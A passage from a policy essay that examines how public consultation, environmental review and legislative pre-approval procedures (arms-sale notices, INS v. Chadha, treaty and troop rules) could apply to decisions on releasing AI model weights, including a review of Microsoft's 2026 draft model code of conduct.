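Researchers can compare a proposed rule with the final one and check whether the rule changed in the direction commenters wanted. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), using more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

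So consultation can change decisions, but it may mainly help people who have the resources to take part. This result does not have to mean that agencies favour companies, because businesses are more likely to submit technical detail that an agency can use. Either way, AI developers would send long comments on a draft release rule, and most of the people whom a misused model might harm would not know about the draft.

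The best figures on late comments come from a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO looked at 123 major rules that agencies had issued from 2003 to 2010 without proposing them first. The agencies invited comments afterwards on 77 of these, but for 26 of the 77, about a third, they never issued a follow-up rule or any other response. When they did respond, they often improved the rule. Late comments are therefore less futile than the Fifth Circuit suggested, at least for rules that an agency can revise.

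It is harder to say how often environmental review changes a project. An agency that expects criticism may improve its plans before it publishes a draft, so comparing the draft with the final version misses part of the effect. One example comes from the early 1990s, when the Department of Energy was under pressure to choose a new reactor to make tritium for nuclear weapons. The review delayed the choice, and meanwhile the Cold War ended and the country needed much less tritium. The energy secretary, James Watkins, told Congress "thank God for NEPA", as the Act is known, because the pressure might otherwise have forced a bad decision. The delay had option value, although the useful information came from events outside the review and the department was lucky that they happened in time.

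Both procedures are slow. The GAO found in 2009 that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that 1,276 impact statements had averaged four and a half years. Well over half of that time passed before the draft was ready, and about a third went into preparing the final version, which includes answering comments. In 2023, Congress set a general limit of two years for impact statements.

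Lawsuits add to this less often than people tend to assume. John Ruple and Kayla Race (2020) estimated that only about one in 450 environmental reviews ended up in court. The Breakthrough Institute, a research centre that favours faster permitting, studied 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the case, and the agencies won about 80 per cent of the time.

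If a new generation of models appears every four months, twelve will appear during a four-year procedure, so nobody could run one for each model. But the comment period usually lasts only a month or two, and most of the procedure is spent preparing evidence and answering objections. A developer that has tested its model and written down the risks has done much of this work before the consultation starts.

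### Whom to consult about AI, and on what

Setting a general rule for releases calls for a different consultation from deciding on a particular release. A rule can specify which dangers are unacceptable, which tests a model must pass and how long a developer must wait before publishing weights. These are largely questions of value, and the public has as much right to a view on them as any expert. Whether a particular model passes the tests is mostly a technical question, and the people consulted need access to the model to answer it.

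*Bounding the Black Box* by Levy and Perl (2026) proposes a division of this kind. A public authority first decides what probability of failure is acceptable and in what conditions the system has to work. Engineers then test each system against that figure without needing to see inside the system. A legislature could therefore consult widely once, and engineers could test many systems quickly afterwards.

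It is hard to choose a limit that anyone can check. With simple random tests, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in *N* uses takes about 3*N* tests without a failure. A limit of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 tests, and the aviation standard that Levy and Perl cite, one failure in a billion hours, would require about three billion hours. Their own method needs fewer tests because it makes assumptions about how failures are distributed. But it measures accidental errors, not deliberate attacks, and they demonstrate it on an automatic braking system. The public could still debate how much risk of misuse is acceptable, but no such test could certify that a model met the limit, because attackers do not choose requests at random.

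Consultations on general AI rules have already taken place. In 2024, the US Commerce Department asked whether the government should restrict open-weight models and received more than 300 comments. About five months after asking, it recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting the models yet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took longer. Homo Digitalis' *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), a response by a Greek digital rights group, reproduces the invitation, which was open to academics, companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and public authorities. The European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, but these counts don't show which submissions changed the text. The final code appeared in July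 2025, nearly a year after the process began and about ten weeks after the legal deadline. A year is acceptable for rules that will cover many models.

For individual models, a developer or regulator could consult four groups, each about something different:

| Group | What to ask | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Affected publics, such as hospitals and people who maintain software | How the model could harm them, and how long they need to prepare | A plain summary of the risks and the planned date |
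| Independent scientists | Whether the tests measure the danger, and what they leave out | The test methods and results, and access to the model |
| Experts with security clearance | Whether the secret evidence supports the decision | Classified results and details of possible attacks |
| Other governments | What the release would do in their countries | A warning and a summary, with more detail for close allies |

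The public should not see instructions for an attack, the security arrangements for the model weights, or some of the test questions. But secrecy can make a consultation duty impossible to enforce. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), residents wanted the Navy to publish an impact statement for bunkers that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny plans to store any there. The Supreme Court said that if the Navy did have such plans, it had to prepare a statement for its own use but did not have to publish it, and no court could check whether the Navy had prepared one.

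Experts with security clearance can fill some of this gap. Since 2015, the American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance in secret has been able to ask a panel of cleared outsiders to argue against the government. A similar panel could see an AI developer's full results and write objections, which the developer or regulator would have to answer. The public could learn how many serious objections the panel raised and how many led to changes. How well this works depends heavily on who chooses the panel. If its members hope to work for the developers or the security agencies later, they may object less.

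Other governments are the easiest group to forget. European countries agreed in the Espoo Convention of 1991 to consult their neighbours about projects, such as power stations, that might cause serious damage across a border, and to notify them no later than their own public. Published weights reach every country at once, so the case for consulting other governments is stronger for them than for most power stations. But it may be unwise to give a hostile government a detailed account of what a new model can do.

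### Microsoft's six-week consultation

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops and asked the public to comment (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). No law required it to do so. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It prohibits help with weapons of mass destruction and requires models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. Customers cannot override these rules, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026).

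Microsoft asked for comments at a good time, before it had trained any model on the code. dpa-AFX's *Microsoft AI Releases Draft Code Of Conduct For MAI Models* (2026) says the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. Microsoft had already consulted experts and business leaders and held focus groups with the public. It also asked for criticism of specific weaknesses. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* lists some of its questions, including where the wording was too loose to evaluate and what would happen when several AI agents worked together.

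The six-week consultation ended in late October. By the start of December, Microsoft had apparently published neither a revised code nor an account of the comments, so the consultation had produced no visible change. It may be unfair to judge the company on this, since it was still within its own timetable. But it had not publicly promised to answer each serious objection, and no court could make it do so. If the code stays the same, commenters will have no way to find out why.

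Meanwhile, Microsoft kept releasing models. On 17 November it announced several, including one for programming and one that finds software vulnerabilities (The Indian Express, *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*). It gave only a small group of customers access to the vulnerability-finding model. It also decided to license its models' weights to customers who want to adapt them, which is harder to reverse than offering a hosted service, though easier than publishing the weights for everyone. The September consultation covered how future models should behave, but not whether to take a step like this. Also on 17 November, Microsoft announced a transparency initiative with more than 40 organisations, but said the reason was that businesses need to see what AI agents do (Microsoft, 2026).

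A code for models also doesn't cover the people who run them. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of Microsoft's rule that a model must never resist shutdown, but ask who controls the shutdown switch and who decides to use it. A consultation on those questions would be more relevant to irreversible releases than one on the meaning of "human flourishing", another of Microsoft's questions.

### When consultation corrects a decision

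Consultation can prevent a mistake only if somebody notices the danger and the decision-maker acts on the warning. In the earlier worked example, a review that caught a share *s* of dangerous models was worth the delay if *s*(1 − *r*) exceeded 0.18, where *r* is the share of harm that people could undo later. For a consultation, *s* is the share of dangerous models that somebody convincingly warns about, multiplied by the share of those warnings that the developer heeds.

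Suppose commenters warn about 60 per cent of dangerous models. If the developer heeds half of the warnings, *s* is 0.3, so the consultation is worth the delay when nobody can undo the harm. If the developer has already promised its customers a release date and heeds only one warning in five, *s* falls to 0.12, and the same consultation is worse than none. Better comments would not help much, because even if commenters warned about every dangerous model, *s* would rise only to 0.2. Holding the consultation before the developer makes the promise would do more good.

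A duty to reply also makes warnings harder to ignore, especially if somebody can enforce it. Without one, a consultation may only record that people objected. That record might still count against the developer in court, but only after the developer had published the weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that outsiders can check whether consultation affects decisions by counting how many changed after a challenge. A low count could mean that the developer fixed most problems before asking anyone. If the count stays at zero over dozens of releases and many serious objections, the developer is probably ignoring them.

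A developer should have to publish its reply to the main objections at least several days before it releases a model's weights. Anyone who thinks the reply ignores a serious danger would then have time to ask a judge for a temporary order delaying the release. The judge would need to decide only whether the developer had answered the objection, not whether the model was safe. Even this limited power would go beyond American environmental law in one respect, because it would apply to private companies. Developers would no doubt complain that rivals could use it to delay them. Keeping the order short and penalizing objections made in bad faith would reduce that risk.

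## Review by a legislature before the decision

Many people would want elected representatives to decide whether a release is wise, or at least to hear about it while they can still affect it. A judge who checks whether a developer has answered an objection does not make that decision. Legislatures already review some decisions in advance, including arms sales, treaties and military deployments. Several of these decisions are hard or impossible to reverse, so the reviews give some idea of what a similar procedure could achieve for AI.

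### What happens if nobody votes

Legislatures never vote on most of what people send them. The most important feature of a review procedure is therefore what happens when the legislature does nothing. Suppose the AI authority from the earlier example plans to publish a model's weights. A legislature could review the plan in four ways:

| Design | What the legislature can do | If it does nothing | Who has to find a majority |
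|---|---|---|---|
| Report and wait | Pass an ordinary law against the release during a set period | The release goes ahead | Opponents of the release |
| Disapproval | Block the release by a special vote during a set period | The release goes ahead | Opponents of the release |
| Required approval | Vote for or against each release | The release does not happen | Supporters of the release |
| Standing rule | Decide in advance which releases the law allows | The existing rule applies | Anyone who wants to change the rule |

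Congress tried several of these designs between 1924 and 1952 to decide whether particular people could stay in the country when the law required their deportation. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). At first, each person needed a private law. A congressman complained in 1937 that the House had spent more than five hours on four of these bills without finishing any. From 1940, the Attorney General could let someone stay unless both houses objected. In 1948, Congress began requiring both houses to approve each case, and within a year a House committee reported that this was "not workable" for the thousands of annual cases. From 1952, either house alone could block the Attorney General's decision.

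Required approval is therefore practical only for rare decisions. A legislature could vote each time an AI authority wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model, which might happen a few times a year, but it could not vote on every update to a hosted model.

### Why an American disapproval usually needs two-thirds

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States from Kenya as a student and stayed after his visa expired. The immigration service decided not to deport him. In 1975, after considering 340 cases, the House of Representatives overruled the service in six, including Chadha's. The House had received the report on him about a year and a half earlier but did not vote until three days before its deadline, and it did so without distributing the resolution or recording the votes.

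The Supreme Court ruled that the House could not do this. The House's vote had changed people's legal rights, so it was legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, pointing out that the ruling undermined similar provisions in nearly 200 laws. He thought Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over its power without any check.

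After *Chadha*, Congress can disapprove of an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A president who wants an arms sale will normally veto a law against it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of those voting in each house to override the veto. If all 100 senators vote, 34 are enough to sustain it. A disapproval procedure now adds little to a report-and-wait requirement except a faster route to a vote.

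Report and wait remains lawful, and Congress has used it successfully. In 1973, it used a waiting period to put new rules of evidence for federal courts on hold, and it passed a revised version in 1975. But judges had proposed those rules, so the president had less reason to defend them than he would a policy of his own. Required approval also remains lawful, because Congress can approve a decision by passing a law. The ruling mainly removed the option in between, in which Congress could block a decision without the president's agreement. Parliaments in other countries may still have this power.

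### Arms sales

Missiles are like published weights in that they are hard to get back once delivered. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) explains that the president must notify Congress 30 days before completing a large sale, or 15 days for NATO members and five other close partners. Congress can pass a joint resolution against the sale during this period, but it has never blocked a sale this way.

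The same service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 274 disapproval resolutions introduced by members of Congress from 1974 to May 2022, of which one became law. That resolution led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan. Congress came closer to blocking a sale in 1986, when it voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the sale. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

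In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency, which let the government complete 22 arms transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates without waiting for congressional review. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 in June, and the House passed three of them in July. President Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override him, so opposition from majorities in both houses did not stop those transfers.

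The Biden administration has since used the emergency exception for Ukraine and Israel, and the Trump administration used it in March 2026 for sales to four countries. The president must explain the emergency to Congress but does not need anyone else to agree that it exists.

Congress can also stop an arms sale by ordinary law at any time until delivery, so it may have months or years after the contract to change its mind. A legislature would have no such period when an authority publishes model weights, because the decision and the delivery happen together. If the equipment becomes more capable after the president has notified Congress, the arms law requires the president to report the improvement at least 45 days before delivery, and a large enough improvement counts as a new sale. An AI law would need a similar rule, because a developer could notify the legislature about one version of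 a model and keep training it until release.

### Regulations, wars and secret operations

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 looks more successful. It lets Congress overturn a federal agency's rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that the Senate can do so by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. The agency may not issue substantially the same rule again unless Congress specifically permits it. By December 2025, Ballotpedia (2025) had counted 42 resolutions that became law, including 22 that year.

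President Trump signed 38 of the 42 successful resolutions. Nearly all of the 42 overturned a previous administration's rules soon after another party took power. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration submitted Biden-era decisions to Congress as rules so that Congress could overturn them. The Act achieves very little when the president defends a rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 208 resolutions introduced in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. President Biden vetoed 11, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

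The Congressional Review Act would also be a poor template for AI releases because it covers general rules but not orders in individual cases, so it would not apply to a decision about one model. It also treats a rule that Congress overturns as if it had never taken effect. That remedy would not work for published weights, because people would keep their copies whatever law Congress passed.

Review under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 comes even later. The resolution requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but the written report is due within 48 hours after the forces go in. A president who lacks authorisation must then withdraw the forces within 60 days, or 90 in some cases. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in one night, and Trump reported to Congress after they had returned. The 60-day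 limit may matter in a long war, but it could not affect this attack, which was already over.

Congress has tried to require earlier notice of covert operations. Under a 1980 law, the president had to tell the intelligence committees about them in advance. In extraordinary cases, he could tell only eight congressional leaders. But the law recognised that notice might come later, if it came "in a timely fashion". In January 1986, Reagan authorised secret arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA director not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. Government lawyers argued that the president could largely decide for himself what was timely. In 1991, Congress required presidents to authorise operations in writing beforehand and to explain any delay in reporting them, but it did not ban late notice. For an AI release, the law should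 set a notice date that the authority cannot move.

### Treaties and troops

Since 2010, British governments have generally had to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty, the government has to explain why it still wants to ratify and wait another 21 days. The Commons can repeat this as often as it likes, so it can in effect block a treaty. The House of Lords can only make the government explain itself. In January 2024, the Lords voted by 214 to 171 to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later.

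In the law's first 15 years, the Commons never voted against ratification. One reason is that the law does not guarantee a vote, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. In 2022, the 21 days for reviewing a trade agreement with Australia ran out without a Commons vote, even though a committee had asked for more time. A power to block is of little use if the people under review can prevent the vote. A law on AI releases could avoid this problem by guaranteeing a vote whenever, say, a tenth of the members ask for one.

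In 1994, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, before it sends soldiers on armed missions. A 2005 law sets out the procedure. For small missions, the government can assume consent unless a parliamentary party or 5 per cent of members ask for a debate within seven days. In an emergency, it can act first, but it has to seek consent immediately and bring the soldiers home if the Bundestag refuses.

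The Bundestag appears never to have refused a request, but its approval has not always been easy to get. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to send troops to support the American campaign against terrorism and feared that members of his coalition would vote against him. He combined the request with a vote of confidence in his government and received 336 votes, two more than he needed.

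The emergency exception can remove the need for legislative approval entirely. In February 2011, German military aircraft evacuated people from Libya, and the government never asked the Bundestag for consent. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that this was lawful. If an emergency mission ends before the Bundestag can consider it, the government must inform members but need not ask for approval, because nothing is left to decide. Under a similar rule for AI, an authority that declared an emergency and published a model's weights before the legislature could consider the decision would never need approval.

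### Proposals that never reached a vote

Congress has never formally refused an arms sale, and the Bundestag has never formally refused a mission, but these records mean different things. A German government needs a majority before it can act, so it has good reason to drop or change a mission that lacks one. An American president needs only enough support in Congress to sustain a veto. Before *Chadha*, when Congress could refuse without the president's signature, it rejected 23 of the 115 plans that presidents submitted for reorganising the government, even though presidents had every reason not to submit plans they expected to lose.

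Opposition in Congress has also changed several arms sales. In 1981, the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Reagan then made written promises about the sale, and the Senate narrowly let it proceed. Congress later required the president to certify before delivery that the sale's conditions had been met. In 2016, members objected to using American aid to pay for F-16 fighters for Pakistan. The US government told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired.

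Much of this bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a large sale 20 to 40 days earlier and generally does not send the notice while a member has a "hold" on the sale. Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* calls these holds one of the few practical tools Congress has. But the department can legally ignore them, and the Stimson Center complains that the government has disregarded the process.

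The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. This influence is hard to measure more precisely because the early consultations are confidential and outsiders can't count the sales that presidents decided not to propose. The threat of refusal probably has more effect when refusal is likely. In 1986, Reagan gave up the Stingers because he was at serious risk of losing the whole sale, whereas in 2019 Trump had enough senators on his side and had less reason to compromise.

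If this also holds for AI, an authority that expects a difficult vote might change its plan before anyone sees it. It could remove dangerous biology from the training data, publish a less capable model, or offer the model only as a hosted service. A legislature might therefore prevent some harmful releases without voting against one.

### Proposals for AI

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill that would make government testing compulsory, covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. The bill would not give Congress a vote on individual models.

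Biometric Update interprets this as Congress keeping the right to decide when to change the threshold. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power and Congress does nothing, those models remain outside the law. Requiring approval here delays regulation rather than the release of models. The bill also provides no fast procedure, so 41 senators could block a vote on the new definition. The lapsed *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* had a similar weakness, because the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to its definition. A better rule would let a new definition take effect for a year and then expire unless Congress approved it.

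The 2025 bill would at least keep Congress informed by requiring the Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days and update the plan every year. The testing programme would develop options, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Most of the procedures above protect the public from a decision to act, but the congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests would protect releases from presidential restrictions. Under *Chadha*, an override would have to be a law, so the president who had imposed the restriction could veto it.

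An expiry date would work better. If a restriction ended after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it, the president would need a majority to keep it in place. The Supreme Court mentioned in *Chadha* that Congress may limit how long it grants a power. The 60 days would delay a safe model, but if Congress failed to act, nobody would have to try to undo an irreversible release.

Letting a legislature decide about one company's model is riskier. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result in *Chadha* on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court, judging particular people without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. An AI company could make the same complaint, especially if some legislators had received donations from its rivals. Powell thought Congress was most accountable when it made general rules. This is a good reason to govern private developers by a standing rule that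 courts apply, and to have the legislature vote on individual releases only when they come from a public authority, which has no private rights to protect.

### When silence should mean no

Congress set different defaults for permanent and temporary decisions in a 1974 law, passed after President Nixon refused to spend money it had approved. A president could cancel spending permanently only if Congress approved by law, but could delay it unless one house objected. *Chadha* made the one-house veto invalid, but the distinction still makes sense. For AI, publishing weights would need a vote in favour, while a hosted release could go ahead unless the legislature objected.

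A decision-maker may try to turn the temporary option into a permanent one. The 1974 law lets the president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In August 2025, the Trump administration asked to cancel $4.9bn of foreign aid about a month before the money was due to expire, so it could withhold the money until the deadline passed without Congress agreeing. Similarly, an AI authority might run a short trial that put copies of the weights on so many customers' computers that a later vote on publication hardly mattered. The rule should therefore cover any transfer of weights that the authority could not undo.

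A default of no is worthwhile only if the legislature would eventually vote often enough. Using the figures from the earlier comparison of deadlines, suppose that a vote stops half of the dangerous models and no safe ones, but the legislature misses its first deadline. If nobody can undo the harm, letting the release go ahead is worth 6.2. Waiting a second period and holding the vote is worth 9.4, while never voting is worth nothing, because nobody gets the model. The default of no is therefore better if the legislature votes in at least about two-thirds of cases.

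If people could undo half the harm, the legislature would have to vote in about 94 per cent of cases. If a dangerous model caused a loss of 200 instead of 100, and nobody could undo any of it, going ahead without a vote would have a negative value. A default of no would then be better even if the legislature never voted.

A small committee with security clearance could vote more often than a full legislature and see secret test results. In the United States, *Chadha* prevents Congress from giving such a committee a binding veto over the executive, but the committee could still question the authority and recommend a vote. Other countries have more freedom. The Danish committee on European affairs that Bovens mentions can already force ministers to change their position before they act.

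But clearance does not make members experts. In 2003, after a secret briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney to express his concerns. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the secrecy prevented him from consulting anyone who was. An AI committee would need technical staff with the same clearance as its members. It would also need the right to refer a release to the full legislature, with a summary that contained no secrets.

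An emergency exception should be narrow. Experience with arms sales suggests that a president who can declare an emergency alone will do so regularly. An authority could respond to a cyberattack by giving defenders hosted access to a model and withdrawing that access later, so it should rarely need to publish weights in a hurry. If the legislature still wanted an exception for weights, it could at least require a judge to agree that hosted access would not be enough.

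### What an independent authority would give up

Each of these powers makes an AI authority less independent. If the authority only has to give notice, it still makes the decision itself, although a committee that controls its budget may influence it. It has to avoid majority opposition under a disapproval procedure, and win majority support if approval is required. A standing rule limits what the authority may do but protects it from pressure over individual cases, as long as the legislature does not keep changing the rule.

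In the United States, letting Congress disapprove a release or requiring it to approve one would also give the president more power over the authority, even if Congress meant to bring the authority under its own control. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, the authority could go ahead only if the president vetoed the resolution, so the authority would want to stay on good terms with the White House. If Congress had to approve the release by law, the president could veto the approval.

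Required approval limits the authority's independence only by letting elected politicians stop a release, not order one. If that independence is meant to protect the authority from pressure to release models too early, the protection remains. But members might use their votes to bargain, for example by refusing to approve a harmless model until the authority built a data centre in their district or changed how the model answered political questions. Requiring members to vote on the release alone and publish their reasons would make such bargains harder but would not prevent private ones.

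Canada's finance minister can overrule the central bank, but it is difficult to do so quietly. In 1961, James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, resigned after disagreeing openly with the government about monetary policy. A law passed in 1967 lets the minister issue a written directive to the Bank after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period, and the Bank must obey it. The government must publish the directive at once and put it before Parliament.

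No minister is known to have issued such a directive. Perhaps ministers and governors have agreed on the main questions. But issuing one would also be politically difficult, because it would make the minister publicly responsible for the policy, and the governor might well resign. By contrast, if a release requires a legislature's approval, the legislature can stop it by not holding a vote, and no one has to explain why.

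A similar power would work for halting an AI release. A minister could stop the authority from publishing weights for 60 days, but would have to make the order and its main reasons public and send any secret evidence to the cleared committee. The authority would have to give notice before a release so that the directive could arrive in time. But no minister should be able to order the authority to publish, because the authority could not take the weights back if the order turned out to be a mistake, whereas the Bank of Canada can change interest rates at its next meeting after a mistaken directive.
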